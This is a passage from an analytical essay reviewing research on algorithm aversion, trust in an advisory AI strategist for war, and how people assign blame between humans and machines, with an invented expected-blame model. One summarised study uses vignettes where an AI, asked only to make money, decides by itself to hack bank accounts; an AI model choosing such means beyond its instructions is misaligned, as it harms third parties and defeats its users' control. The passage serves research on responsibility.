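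Zehnle found that responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. War is closer to public safety, which suggests more resistance to an AI strategist. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was lower for tasks that involve moral judgement (by 0.204), which also suggests resistance. But acceptance was lower when the AI carried out decisions than when it only advised (by 0.335), which favours a system that makes recommendations and leaves the orders to humans. Surprisingly, they found no clear difference between tasks that affect only the user and tasks that affect other people. This is weak evidence about war, since few of the experiments can have involved harm on that scale.

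Together, the meta-analyses suggest that a leader who trusts the AI strategist's record would be at most mildly reluctant to use it at first. They provide little evidence that people have a strong, general dislike of machine advice.

### More use is not always better

Organisations have tried many ways to make people more willing to use algorithms. Whether this improves decisions depends on which advice people would otherwise have rejected.

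In the earlier invented case of 100 decisions, the machine and the staff are both right in 50 and disagree in 30. The machine is right in 20 of those disagreements and the staff in 10. A leader who cannot tell good advice from bad, and who follows the machine in half of the disagreements, will follow 10 pieces of good advice and reject 5 pieces of bad advice, making 65 correct decisions in all. If an adviser persuades the leader to follow the machine in 80% of the disagreements, the total rises to 68, although the leader still cannot tell good advice from bad and now follows bad advice eight times rather than five.

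If the staff were right in 20 of the disagreements and the machine in only 10, the same persuasion would lower the total from 65 to 62. A method that increases reliance on good and bad advice alike helps when the machine is better than the people using it, but encourages automation bias when it is worse. Ideally, a method would make people follow good advice more and bad advice less, but few experiments test for this.

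### Letting people adjust the advice

The best-known way to get people to accept an algorithm's advice is to let them change its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to make 20 forecasts, such as how high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model was available and what its average error was (17.5 percentiles for the test scores). Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones. Others could choose the model and then adjust each forecast within a limit, or overrule up to 10 of the 20.

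| Study | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could adjust each forecast | Chose it when they could overrule 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test scores) | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2 (airline passengers) | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3 (test scores) | 816 | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | not tested |

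The amount of control hardly mattered. In Study 3, nearly as many people chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved a forecast by only about 5 on average.

In Studies 1 and 3, people who could make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who could make none. In Study 2, the improvement was too small to be sure of. Letting people overrule 10 forecasts was less successful. In Study 2, it raised use of the model from 47% to 77% but barely changed accuracy, partly because people who chose the model then made large changes to its forecasts.

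People gained accuracy by giving up their own forecasts, and their corrections to the model added little. In a fourth study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 participants chose how to make a second round of forecasts. Those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unaltered and 17.9 for those who adjusted them by up to 10 percentiles. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Those who adjusted the forecasts without limit were off by 20.3. Because participants chose their own methods, the groups may have differed in other ways, but unlimited adjustment was also worse than using the model unaltered in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods.

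After the first round of this fourth study, participants learned how far their forecasts had missed. Those who had to use the model's exact output became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, while those who could adjust the output did not. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. A leader who had some hand in the AI strategist's earlier plans might therefore react less harshly to a failure like the garrison error, though this is a guess based on a forecasting task in which a bad miss cost a few cents.

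The method may also be hard to transfer to strategy. A forecast is a single number, and changing it by two percentiles does little damage. But the parts of a military plan depend on one another, so a leader who delays a landing by one day may lose the air cover that the rest of the plan assumes. In a disagreement case, the leader may also have to choose between two incompatible plans, which small adjustments will not reconcile.

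In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human, and chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could monitor and adjust the recommendations, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but accuracy fell. Participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

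The two results are compatible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the model used their own, much worse forecasts, so almost anything that kept them using the model improved their results. Sele and Chugunova's participants had an alternative as good as the algorithm, so using the algorithm more brought no benefit in itself, and the outcome depended on the quality of their corrections. Letting staff adjust the AI strategist's advice should therefore help most when the AI is far better than they are. If it is only slightly better, the harm from poor corrections could outweigh the benefit of greater use.

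Corrections can be valuable if the person knows something that the algorithm does not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors and their small ones were mostly unnecessary. A limit on the size of adjustments would block the useful ones in such a company. It would also block useful corrections from a leader with a secret source in the adversary's cabinet.

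### Showing how the model works

People often say they distrust algorithms because they cannot see how the algorithms work. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation would help. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Half of them saw graphs of how each factor raised or lowered the model's prediction. The model added these contributions together, so the graphs showed exactly how it reached its predictions.

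Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting participants adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising use from 51.1% to 73.9% and reducing the average error from 128 bicycles to 110. People who saw the graphs had slightly smaller errors (109 against 116), but that could also be due to chance.

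Transparency may still have a modest benefit for accuracy. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they began, and may not have studied them. In their meta-analysis, Li and colleagues found no clear effect of showing how an AI works, but only 7 of their 287 effect sizes involved it, too few to settle the question. Telling people what data the AI uses seemed to help a little, though the evidence was borderline (p = .062).

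For the leader, the more important use of an explanation is to show whether the fault behind the garrison error also affects the next plan. If it does, the explanation would rightly make the leader less willing to follow the advice, but an experiment that measured only acceptance would count that explanation as a failure. The bicycle experiment gives some hope that people can sometimes improve on a good model when they see its output. Of the 280 participants, 68 had smaller errors than the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

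### Persuasion and its risks

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, about half a standard deviation. The 0.23 average compares people who received an intervention with people who did not, whereas Zehnle's −0.21 compares AI with humans, so the two figures don't show that a typical intervention cancels the typical aversion.

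Capogrosso and colleagues measured whether aversion fell, which can happen without decisions improving. Two of the approaches they consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate or helps anyone notice when it is wrong. An official who told the leader that allied governments were pleased with their own AI strategists would be encouraging the leader to accept the next plan, whether it was good or bad.

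People do follow bad machine advice. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged criminal defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Governments often require a human in such decisions to catch the machine's errors. An intervention that makes that human more accepting of all machine advice weakens this safeguard, and does the most damage when the machine is wrong and the human would otherwise have objected.

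## How observers divide blame between humans and machines

Most of the people who judge the garrison failure will be bereaved families, journalists, legislators and members of an inquiry, who never had to choose between the AI strategist's advice and the staff's. They will want to know who was at fault. Blame is a separate judgement from trust, so the experiments on trust do not settle how they will react.

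Psychologists study how people assign blame by using short fictional stories in which someone is harmed. Participants rate how much blame each party deserves, usually from 0 to 100, and the researchers vary a detail such as whether the driver was a human or a computer. A blame asymmetry exists when people assign different blame for the same error and harm depending on whether a human or a machine made the error.

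Many of these researchers draw on the Path Model of Blame, a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, people first ask whether a party caused the harm, and then whether it did so intentionally. They then consider the party's reasons if the harm was intentional, or whether it had a duty and the ability to prevent the harm if it was not. A machine could do better or worse than a human on each question, so the theory gives no reason to expect that people will always blame the same side more. Which side they blame more depends heavily on what researchers compare.

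### A machine alone and a human alone

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Some participants read about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. Participants blamed the self-driving cars more than the human drivers for the same mistakes.

A second study, with 317 people, compared simple, complex and novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle (a novel situation). Participants again blamed automated cars more than human drivers in complex and novel situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. They did make allowances for difficulty, as average blame per story across both types of driver was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Franklin and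 colleagues had expected people to be more lenient towards machines in novel situations, which machines handle badly, but participants were not.

Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between cars and humans was small. They argue that it could still matter in public life because newspapers and neighbours may turn a slight majority view into a widely held one, but they did not test this.

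Franklin and colleagues reject the explanation that people blame machines more for failing because they expect them to be more reliable. Their participants said they had expected a mistake slightly more from the machine (an average rating of 5.35, against 5.02 for the human). This test is weak because participants answered only after reading five stories in a row about the same type of driver crashing. The researchers also suggest that people may demand more of machines without expecting more of them, but they could not check this.

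Other research has found the opposite asymmetry. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites studies in which people considered humans more blameworthy than machines for immoral decisions, and felt more moral outrage when a human discriminated than when an algorithm did. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), however, participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for bail decisions, whether the AI or human made the decision or only advised on it. The AI strategist would be an adviser, so this result deserves some weight.

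In their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by outcomes, which suggests a way to reconcile such results. Nobody in Franklin's stories meant to crash, so people may blame a human driver less, while they judge a self-driving car by the damage. When a manager turns down applicants because of their race, observers infer hostility and judge the manager harshly for it, but they are less ready to infer hostility from a program's output. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, which reports an experiment with human and AI managers, offers a similar explanation for its results, although the researchers did not measure what intentions people inferred.

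The garrison forecast was an honest mistake with a terrible outcome. If Hidalgo's account holds in war, which is an inference, people would blame a machine for this kind of error more than they would blame a general.

### A pilot, a drone and an AI

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, used a scenario closer to military command, adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. The agent in control of the missile must either launch it and risk killing the child, or cancel the strike and risk the bombing.

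In the first study, 720 people each read one of six versions. The agent was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI, and it either launched or cancelled. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated how much blame the agent deserved, and explained both answers.

Many participants, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, would not accept that a machine can make a moral decision. They wrote, for example, that "it's a machine" or that it was "merely programmed". Most of them gave the machine little or no blame, and the researchers left this group out of the analysis. Malle and colleagues point out that this should not affect the comparison between launching and cancelling. But the results describe only people who accept that a machine can deserve blame, so they overstate how much blame the public as a whole would give it.

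Among the participants who remained, only 22% thought the agent's decision was wrong, but the pattern differed between humans and machines.

| Share who called the decision morally wrong | Agent cancelled the strike | Agent launched the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

The blame ratings had a similar pattern. After the researchers adjusted for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. The effect was small (d = 0.22) but statistically significant (p = .017). The drone and the AI did not differ.

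Who received more blame depended on the decision. People blamed the human more than the machine for cancelling, but blamed the machine more for launching.

The second and third studies asked participants what the agent *should* do before revealing what it did, to test whether the difference in blame arose because people thought a human had a stronger duty to launch. Support for launching was 83% for the human, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone, so participants set the same standard for all three. The second study, with 549 people, also replicated the blame result with the AI, with a slightly larger effect (9.6 points in each direction).

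Malle and colleagues think the difference comes from the excuses available to each agent. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved decision, and one who cancels is defying it. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command, and so excuse it less for obeying and blame it less for disobeying.

In the third study, with 556 people, some participants read about a pilot who had checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. They blamed this pilot only 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for the ordinary pilot. The difference fits the explanation but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .07). When the researchers made the drone seem less independent by calling it "autonomous" only once, the asymmetry between drone and pilot was no longer significant.

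In a later chapter, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) add that people can imagine what it is like for a human to face such a decision, and so can supply reasons on the human's behalf, but cannot do this for a machine. Malle and Scheutz conclude that a machine would have to state its justifications explicitly for people to accept its decisions.

A head of government is more like the pilot with full authority than the ordinary pilot, because nobody above them approved the plan. The extra blame for defying orders should therefore mostly disappear. It might return if the public saw the AI strategist's recommendation as the official plan, as participants saw the commanders' decision, but none of these experiments tested that.

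### When a human and a machine share control

A leader who uses an AI strategist shares responsibility for the decision with it, and people may divide blame between two partners differently from how they judge either one alone. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied cars with a main driver and a standby driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated blame and causal responsibility, which the researchers analysed together.

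In some stories only the standby driver made a mistake, swerving into the pedestrian when the main driver was on a safe course. In the first study, with 786 people, the standby driver in these stories scored about 64 points higher than the main driver. Whether the standby driver was a human or a machine made a difference of only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

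In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both made mistakes. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in these stories. A second study, with 382 people, found nearly the same gap.

The gap appeared because people blamed a machine less when it had a human partner. In the first study, a machine acting as the main driver received a blame score of 68 when the standby driver was also a machine and 57 when the standby driver was a human, for identical behaviour. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76, while a machine on standby behind a human scored 49.

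The direction of this result seems fairly secure, but its size seems uncertain. In three further studies by Awad and colleagues, the gap was about 4, 11 and 3 points, and the smallest gap came from the largest sample, of 2,000 people. One study used a dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, so the studies are not exact repeats.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such discount for machines. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants gave more blame to whichever one broke a norm, and the increase was no larger for humans than for machines. Blaming one also reduced the blame they gave the other.

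The disagreement may come from the relationship between the human and the machine. In Awad's cars, one driver was supposed to monitor the other, and people may assume that a human working alongside a machine is ultimately in charge. In Meier's stories, the humans and machines acted independently. A leader who reviews the AI strategist's plan before approving it is more like Awad's human drivers, and the public might expect the leader to have caught the error.

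People may also divide credit differently from blame. PsyPost (2023) reports on an experiment by Longin and colleagues about AI driving assistants. Participants held an active assistant more responsible when it helped to avoid an accident than when the car crashed, but they did not judge the human driver differently in the two cases. Longin suggests that people have looser standards for credit than for blame. If that carried over to war, the leader would have to share credit for a victory with the AI strategist but could not shift as much of the blame for a defeat.

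### The human partner's share

Awad's stories compare the human in a car with the machine in the same car. A leader deciding which adviser to follow needs a comparison between a human who worked with a machine and one who worked with another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four studies with 1,801 participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*.

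Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had caused some harm, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI or a second employee. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being that employee.

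| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (serious harm) | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 (filing error) | | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

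Participants assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the human worked with an AI. They did this even when judging themselves, although nothing in the story implicated them and they could easily have blamed the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy helped explain the effect. People thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, so the human seemed more able to question the result. How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that the AI threatened their own worth.

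All four studies used bank lending, and none was preregistered. Their stories also left the cause of the harm unclear, whereas investigators of a military failure would usually know who recommended the plan and who approved it. Some evidence on advisers, as opposed to teammates, is contrary. The 2025 paper on advice and punishment cites an experiment in which people felt the same degree of shared responsibility whether their advice came from a human or an AI.

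In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user gives an instruction to an AI, and the AI hacks into bank accounts. On average, participants in the second study rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (73 against 60) but about equally blameworthy (65 against 62). These averages combine three versions of the story with very different results, so they do not by themselves show that people recognize what a machine did but partly excuse it for being a machine.

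| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Ratings of causality followed the same pattern, so neither average describes how people judged any of the three cases. People gave most of the blame to whoever chose the crime. The more independent AI, which also chose its own goal, received no more blame than the one that chose only the method.

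Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. People judged the human more harshly than an AI that did the same thing in every comparison. When the hacker chose the crime independently, a human received 94 and an AI 74. When the hacker was following an instruction to hack, a human received 87 and an AI 47. For giving that instruction, a human received 87 and an AI 57. The comparisons are between separately recruited groups of roughly 50 to 80 people, but the differences are large.

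When one person carries out another's order, people normally blame the one who carried it out at least as much as the one who gave it. In Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, one man told another to attack a woman, who died. The 90 participants in the first study gave slightly more blame to the attacker than to the man who had instructed him (54 against 46). When Carro and Lagnado's AI carried out the order, the person who gave it received nearly twice as much blame as the AI. People seem to put much more of the blame on the person who gives an order when a machine carries it out than when a human does.

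In one of Carro and Lagnado's later studies, the story also mentioned a developer that had either ignored warnings from its safety tests or failed to test properly. Participants then blamed the user less, but their judgement of the AI hardly changed. This suggests that a leader might escape some blame by pointing to a negligent contractor, even if pointing to the AI strategist achieved little.

The AI strategist does not quite match any of these stories. It chooses the method, like the AI that decided to hack, but the leader sees the plan and approves it. Carro and Lagnado's user only asked for money and had not agreed to a crime, which probably explains much of the leniency toward the user. Observers could be less lenient toward a leader who approved the plan in advance.

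### Who inherits the machine's share of fault

Courts cannot punish a machine or make it pay, so people must direct some of the blame they would like to give it elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues examined this in a preregistered experiment with 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each juror considered two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

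The jurors first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and had to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript happened to divide the blame the same way at first, but they then treated the AI's 15% share quite differently.

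| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| Another juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| The remaining juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

The juror in the second row held the company responsible for everything its AI had done. The next juror kept the other parties' shares of fault in about the same proportions. The last juror reduced the company's share and shifted fault to the user and the victim, who would receive less compensation as a result.

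Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves to the victim or user. How often it occurs depends on where one thinks the AI's share should go. If the company should absorb all of it, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the remaining parties may keep their original proportions of fault, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). Even the lower figure may include jurors who just changed their minds, because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told to leave out the AI.

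The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, whom she called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, often despite having little control over what happened.

Two crashes that Awad and colleagues describe fit the argument. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer after neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but later investigation did not support it. The federal safety agency did not find Tesla at fault. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian after both the car and its back-up driver reacted too late. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, and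 press coverage focused on the driver's distraction.

The experiments support Elish only in part. Nyilasy's participants placed extra responsibility on a human whom nothing in the story implicated, which is close to what Elish describes. Awad's result supports her less clearly, because the human drivers in those stories could have prevented the death, and the gap came from leniency towards the machine. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the crime, so the nearest human does not always take most of the blame. Most of Nguyen's jurors assigned the AI no fault that could have shifted to a human.

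It is also unclear whether the nearest human after a failed operation would be the leader who approved the plan or a staff officer who prepared the AI strategist's data and passed on its advice. If Elish is right, the officer may be more likely to be blamed than people usually assume. But leaders are more visible, and they have the authority to reject the plan.

### Intention, control and reliability

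Researchers have proposed that people blame humans and machines differently because they attribute different intentions to each, because they think a machine could not have acted otherwise, or because they expect machines to be more reliable. These explanations can lead to opposite predictions. People should blame a machine less for cruelty if they think it has no intentions, but more for an accident if they expect it to be flawless.

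The ability to act otherwise has the best experimental support because several researchers varied it directly. Carro and Lagnado changed who chose the crime, and Malle and colleagues changed how independent the drone and the pilot appeared. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) describe an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as its human partner, but blamed a robot without autonomy about as little as they blamed the surroundings. They also cite an exception, a study in which people gave more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

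It is less clear whether people need to see a mind in a machine to blame it. According to PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), a press release about research by Minjoo Joo, participants blamed AI systems more for real moral transgressions when they thought the systems had more human-like minds. In Nguyen's experiment, however, jurors who saw more capacity for planning or feeling in the chatbots they used every day were hardly more likely to find an AI at fault (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). The jurors were not rating the systems in the cases, which may explain part of the difference.

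Of these explanations, expected reliability matters most when a machine has an excellent record, but it has had the least direct testing in research on blame. None of these experiments varied what participants were told about a machine's past record. We therefore do not know whether the AI strategist's two good years would make people more forgiving of the garrison error or angrier about it.

### Do people judge machines more harshly?

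Whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same harm depends on the case. They blamed automated cars that crashed on their own slightly more than human drivers, but when an AI and a human committed the same bank fraud, they did not blame the AI more. In the bail studies, they made little distinction between the two. In the missile dilemma, the result depended on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. People are more likely to blame a machine heavily when it appears to have chosen the harmful action itself and no human could have stopped it.

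An AI strategist that only gives advice does not meet that description, because a human must approve its plans. If these results extend to war, many people would blame the leader if a plan the leader approved failed, and some would refuse to blame the machine at all. The leader might also be held more responsible than if the advice had come from the chief of staff. The estimate of 7 to 14 points comes from stories about bank employees, so it is better evidence that such a difference could exist than of its size for a head of government.

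Participants also gave their ratings with little effort, by reading a few paragraphs about strangers and moving a slider. A real public would know the leader's party, hear the generals' side of the story and see the funerals, and any of these could matter more than whether the bad advice came from a machine. A leader deciding whether to follow the AI strategist can only guess at the public's reaction, and that guess may affect the decision even if it is wrong.

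## How expected blame changes the choice to follow or override

Blame for following is the public blame that leaders expect if they take the machine's advice and it fails, and blame for overriding is what they expect if they reject the advice and their own choice fails.

### A simple model with invented numbers

Suppose the machine and the staff disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let q be the chance that the machine is right. Choosing the wrong side causes harm, and S is the weight the decision-maker gives to the harm itself. F is the blame for following the machine and O is the blame for overriding it, both on the same scale as S.

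Someone who follows the machine goes wrong with probability 1 − q and then bears S + F. Someone who overrides it goes wrong with probability q and then bears S + O. The expected costs are therefore:

cost of following = (1 − q) × (S + F)

cost of overriding = q × (S + O)

Overriding costs less when q(S + O) < (1 − q)(S + F). Moving every term with q to the left gives q(2S + F + O) < S + F, so the decision-maker overrides when:

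q < (S + F) ÷ (2S + F + O)

The right-hand side is a threshold. Blame changes the choice only when F and O differ. If they are equal, the threshold is 50% however large they are, and the decision-maker goes with whichever judgment is more likely to be right.

| S | F | O | Overrides if the machine's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 37.5% |
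| 20 | 3 | 1 | 52.3% |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Suppose S = 2, F = 3 and O = 1, and the machine is right in 60% of disagreements. The average loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 from following it and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from overriding it, so the decision-maker overrides the machine even though it is right more often. If the two kinds of blame are swapped, so that F = 1 and O = 3, and the machine is right in only 40% of disagreements, the average loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from following and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 from overriding. The decision-maker then follows the machine even though it is wrong more often. Both decision-makers know exactly how accurate the machine is, but to an observer the first seems to have algorithm aversion and the second automation bias.

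The last two rows of the table show that blame affects the choice less when the decision-maker cares more about the harm. A leader who gives the soldiers' lives a weight of 20 will follow a machine that is right in slightly more than half of disagreements, while one who cares only about blame will override it even if it is right in nearly three-quarters of them.

In the earlier invented case of 100 decisions, the machine was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%. A leader with S = 2, F = 3 and O = 1 would still follow it every time, so fear of blame would not reduce the number of correct decisions. If S fell to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 70%. The leader would then override the machine in all 30 disagreements and get 60 decisions right instead of 70.

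Blame for overriding also depends on whether anyone finds out that the machine had advised something else. Suppose the blame for a failed override is 4 if the rejected advice becomes public and 0 if it stays secret. A 25% chance of publicity makes O equal to 1, and with S = 2 and F = 3 the threshold is 62.5%. Raising the chance to 75% lifts O to 3 and brings the threshold back to 50%. If publicity were certain, O would be 4 and the threshold would fall to 45%, making the leader slightly too willing to follow.

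The model leaves out credit. If a successful override earns credit of C and a success from following the machine earns none, the threshold becomes (S + F + C) ÷ (2S + F + O + C). With S = 2, F = 1, O = 3 and C = 2, it is 50%, so the credit exactly offsets the extra blame for a failed override. People who hope to look clever may therefore override a machine even where observers punish failed overrides severely.

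### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models that hope more formally. A worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur, and a manager sees the worker's forecast, the algorithm's forecast and the result. Half of the workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager does not. Workers care only about convincing the manager that they are skilled, so S in the simple model is zero.

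The firm would like skilled workers to use their own judgement and weak ones to copy the algorithm, but Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove skill, so every weak worker would want to do it too. In the outcome he derives, weak workers override often enough that an override no longer proves skill. Without the algorithm, all workers report their honest forecasts, because accuracy is then the only sign of skill.

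In his numerical example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and weak workers 55%. When weak workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it only about 1.5% of the time, although it is right in 55% of those cases. Workers who have the algorithm average 58.5% accuracy, which is lower than the algorithm alone and almost the same as if the firm had never bought it. Ideal use would give 61%.

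With the example's numbers, Weitzner's formulas also show that F is slightly larger than O. The manager starts with a 50% belief that the worker is skilled. That belief drops to 45.3% after the worker follows the algorithm and fails, and to 46.2% after the worker overrides it and fails. After a success, it rises to 52.7% if the worker followed the algorithm and 53.4% if the worker overrode it, so credit favours overriding too. The differences are tiny, but a worker with nothing else at stake will act on them.

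This is a theoretical model that was not tested on participants, so it shows only that rational people could behave this way. Weitzner points to a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but he accepts that some of them may have been mistaken. The model also applies only if the manager finds out whether the rejected forecast was correct, which is easy with company earnings but usually impossible with a war plan that nobody carried out.

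Some experiments support the assumption that relying on a machine makes people look less able. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, ran three studies with short written cases. The first tested whether people object to the computer or to a doctor's need for any outside advice. According to Weitzner, patients rated doctors who used computerised recommendations lower than those who did not. This suggests that using the machine harms a doctor's reputation, which belongs on the F side of the model. The finding does not measure F against O, which would require comparing doctors who followed bad advice with doctors who rejected good advice.

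Concern for reputation can change how much people rely on AI. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites two of David Almog's earlier experiments. In one, people who worried about their image disregarded AI recommendations even though other people's opinions of them didn't affect their pay. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Both results fit Weitzner's account.

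### How people judge doctors who defy a machine

Observers judge a doctor's use of a decision aid differently once a patient has been harmed. In the first of two experiments in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computer decision aid. Doctors who used the aid got less credit for a good result and less blame for a bad one. This trade-off may explain why a reputation study and a negligence study can have opposite results.

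The second experiment came closer to a disagreement case. Pezzo and Pezzo gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a diagnosis had gone wrong. The doctor had agreed with the aid, heeded it against their own opinion, defied it or used no aid. Participants faulted doctors who agreed with the aid or heeded it less than doctors who used no aid. They faulted doctors who defied the aid about as much as those who used none, so O was larger than F.

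The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted how a layperson would respond. This matters because the model is about the blame people expect, and doctors who can predict how jurors will react have a reason to adjust their decisions in advance.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) varied the AI's advice as well as the doctor's response. Participants, recruited to represent US adults, read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

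Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans and German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the verdict to a lay jury. A higher rating in the table means less blame.

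| Participants in the analysis | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Non-standard advice, accepted | Non-standard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
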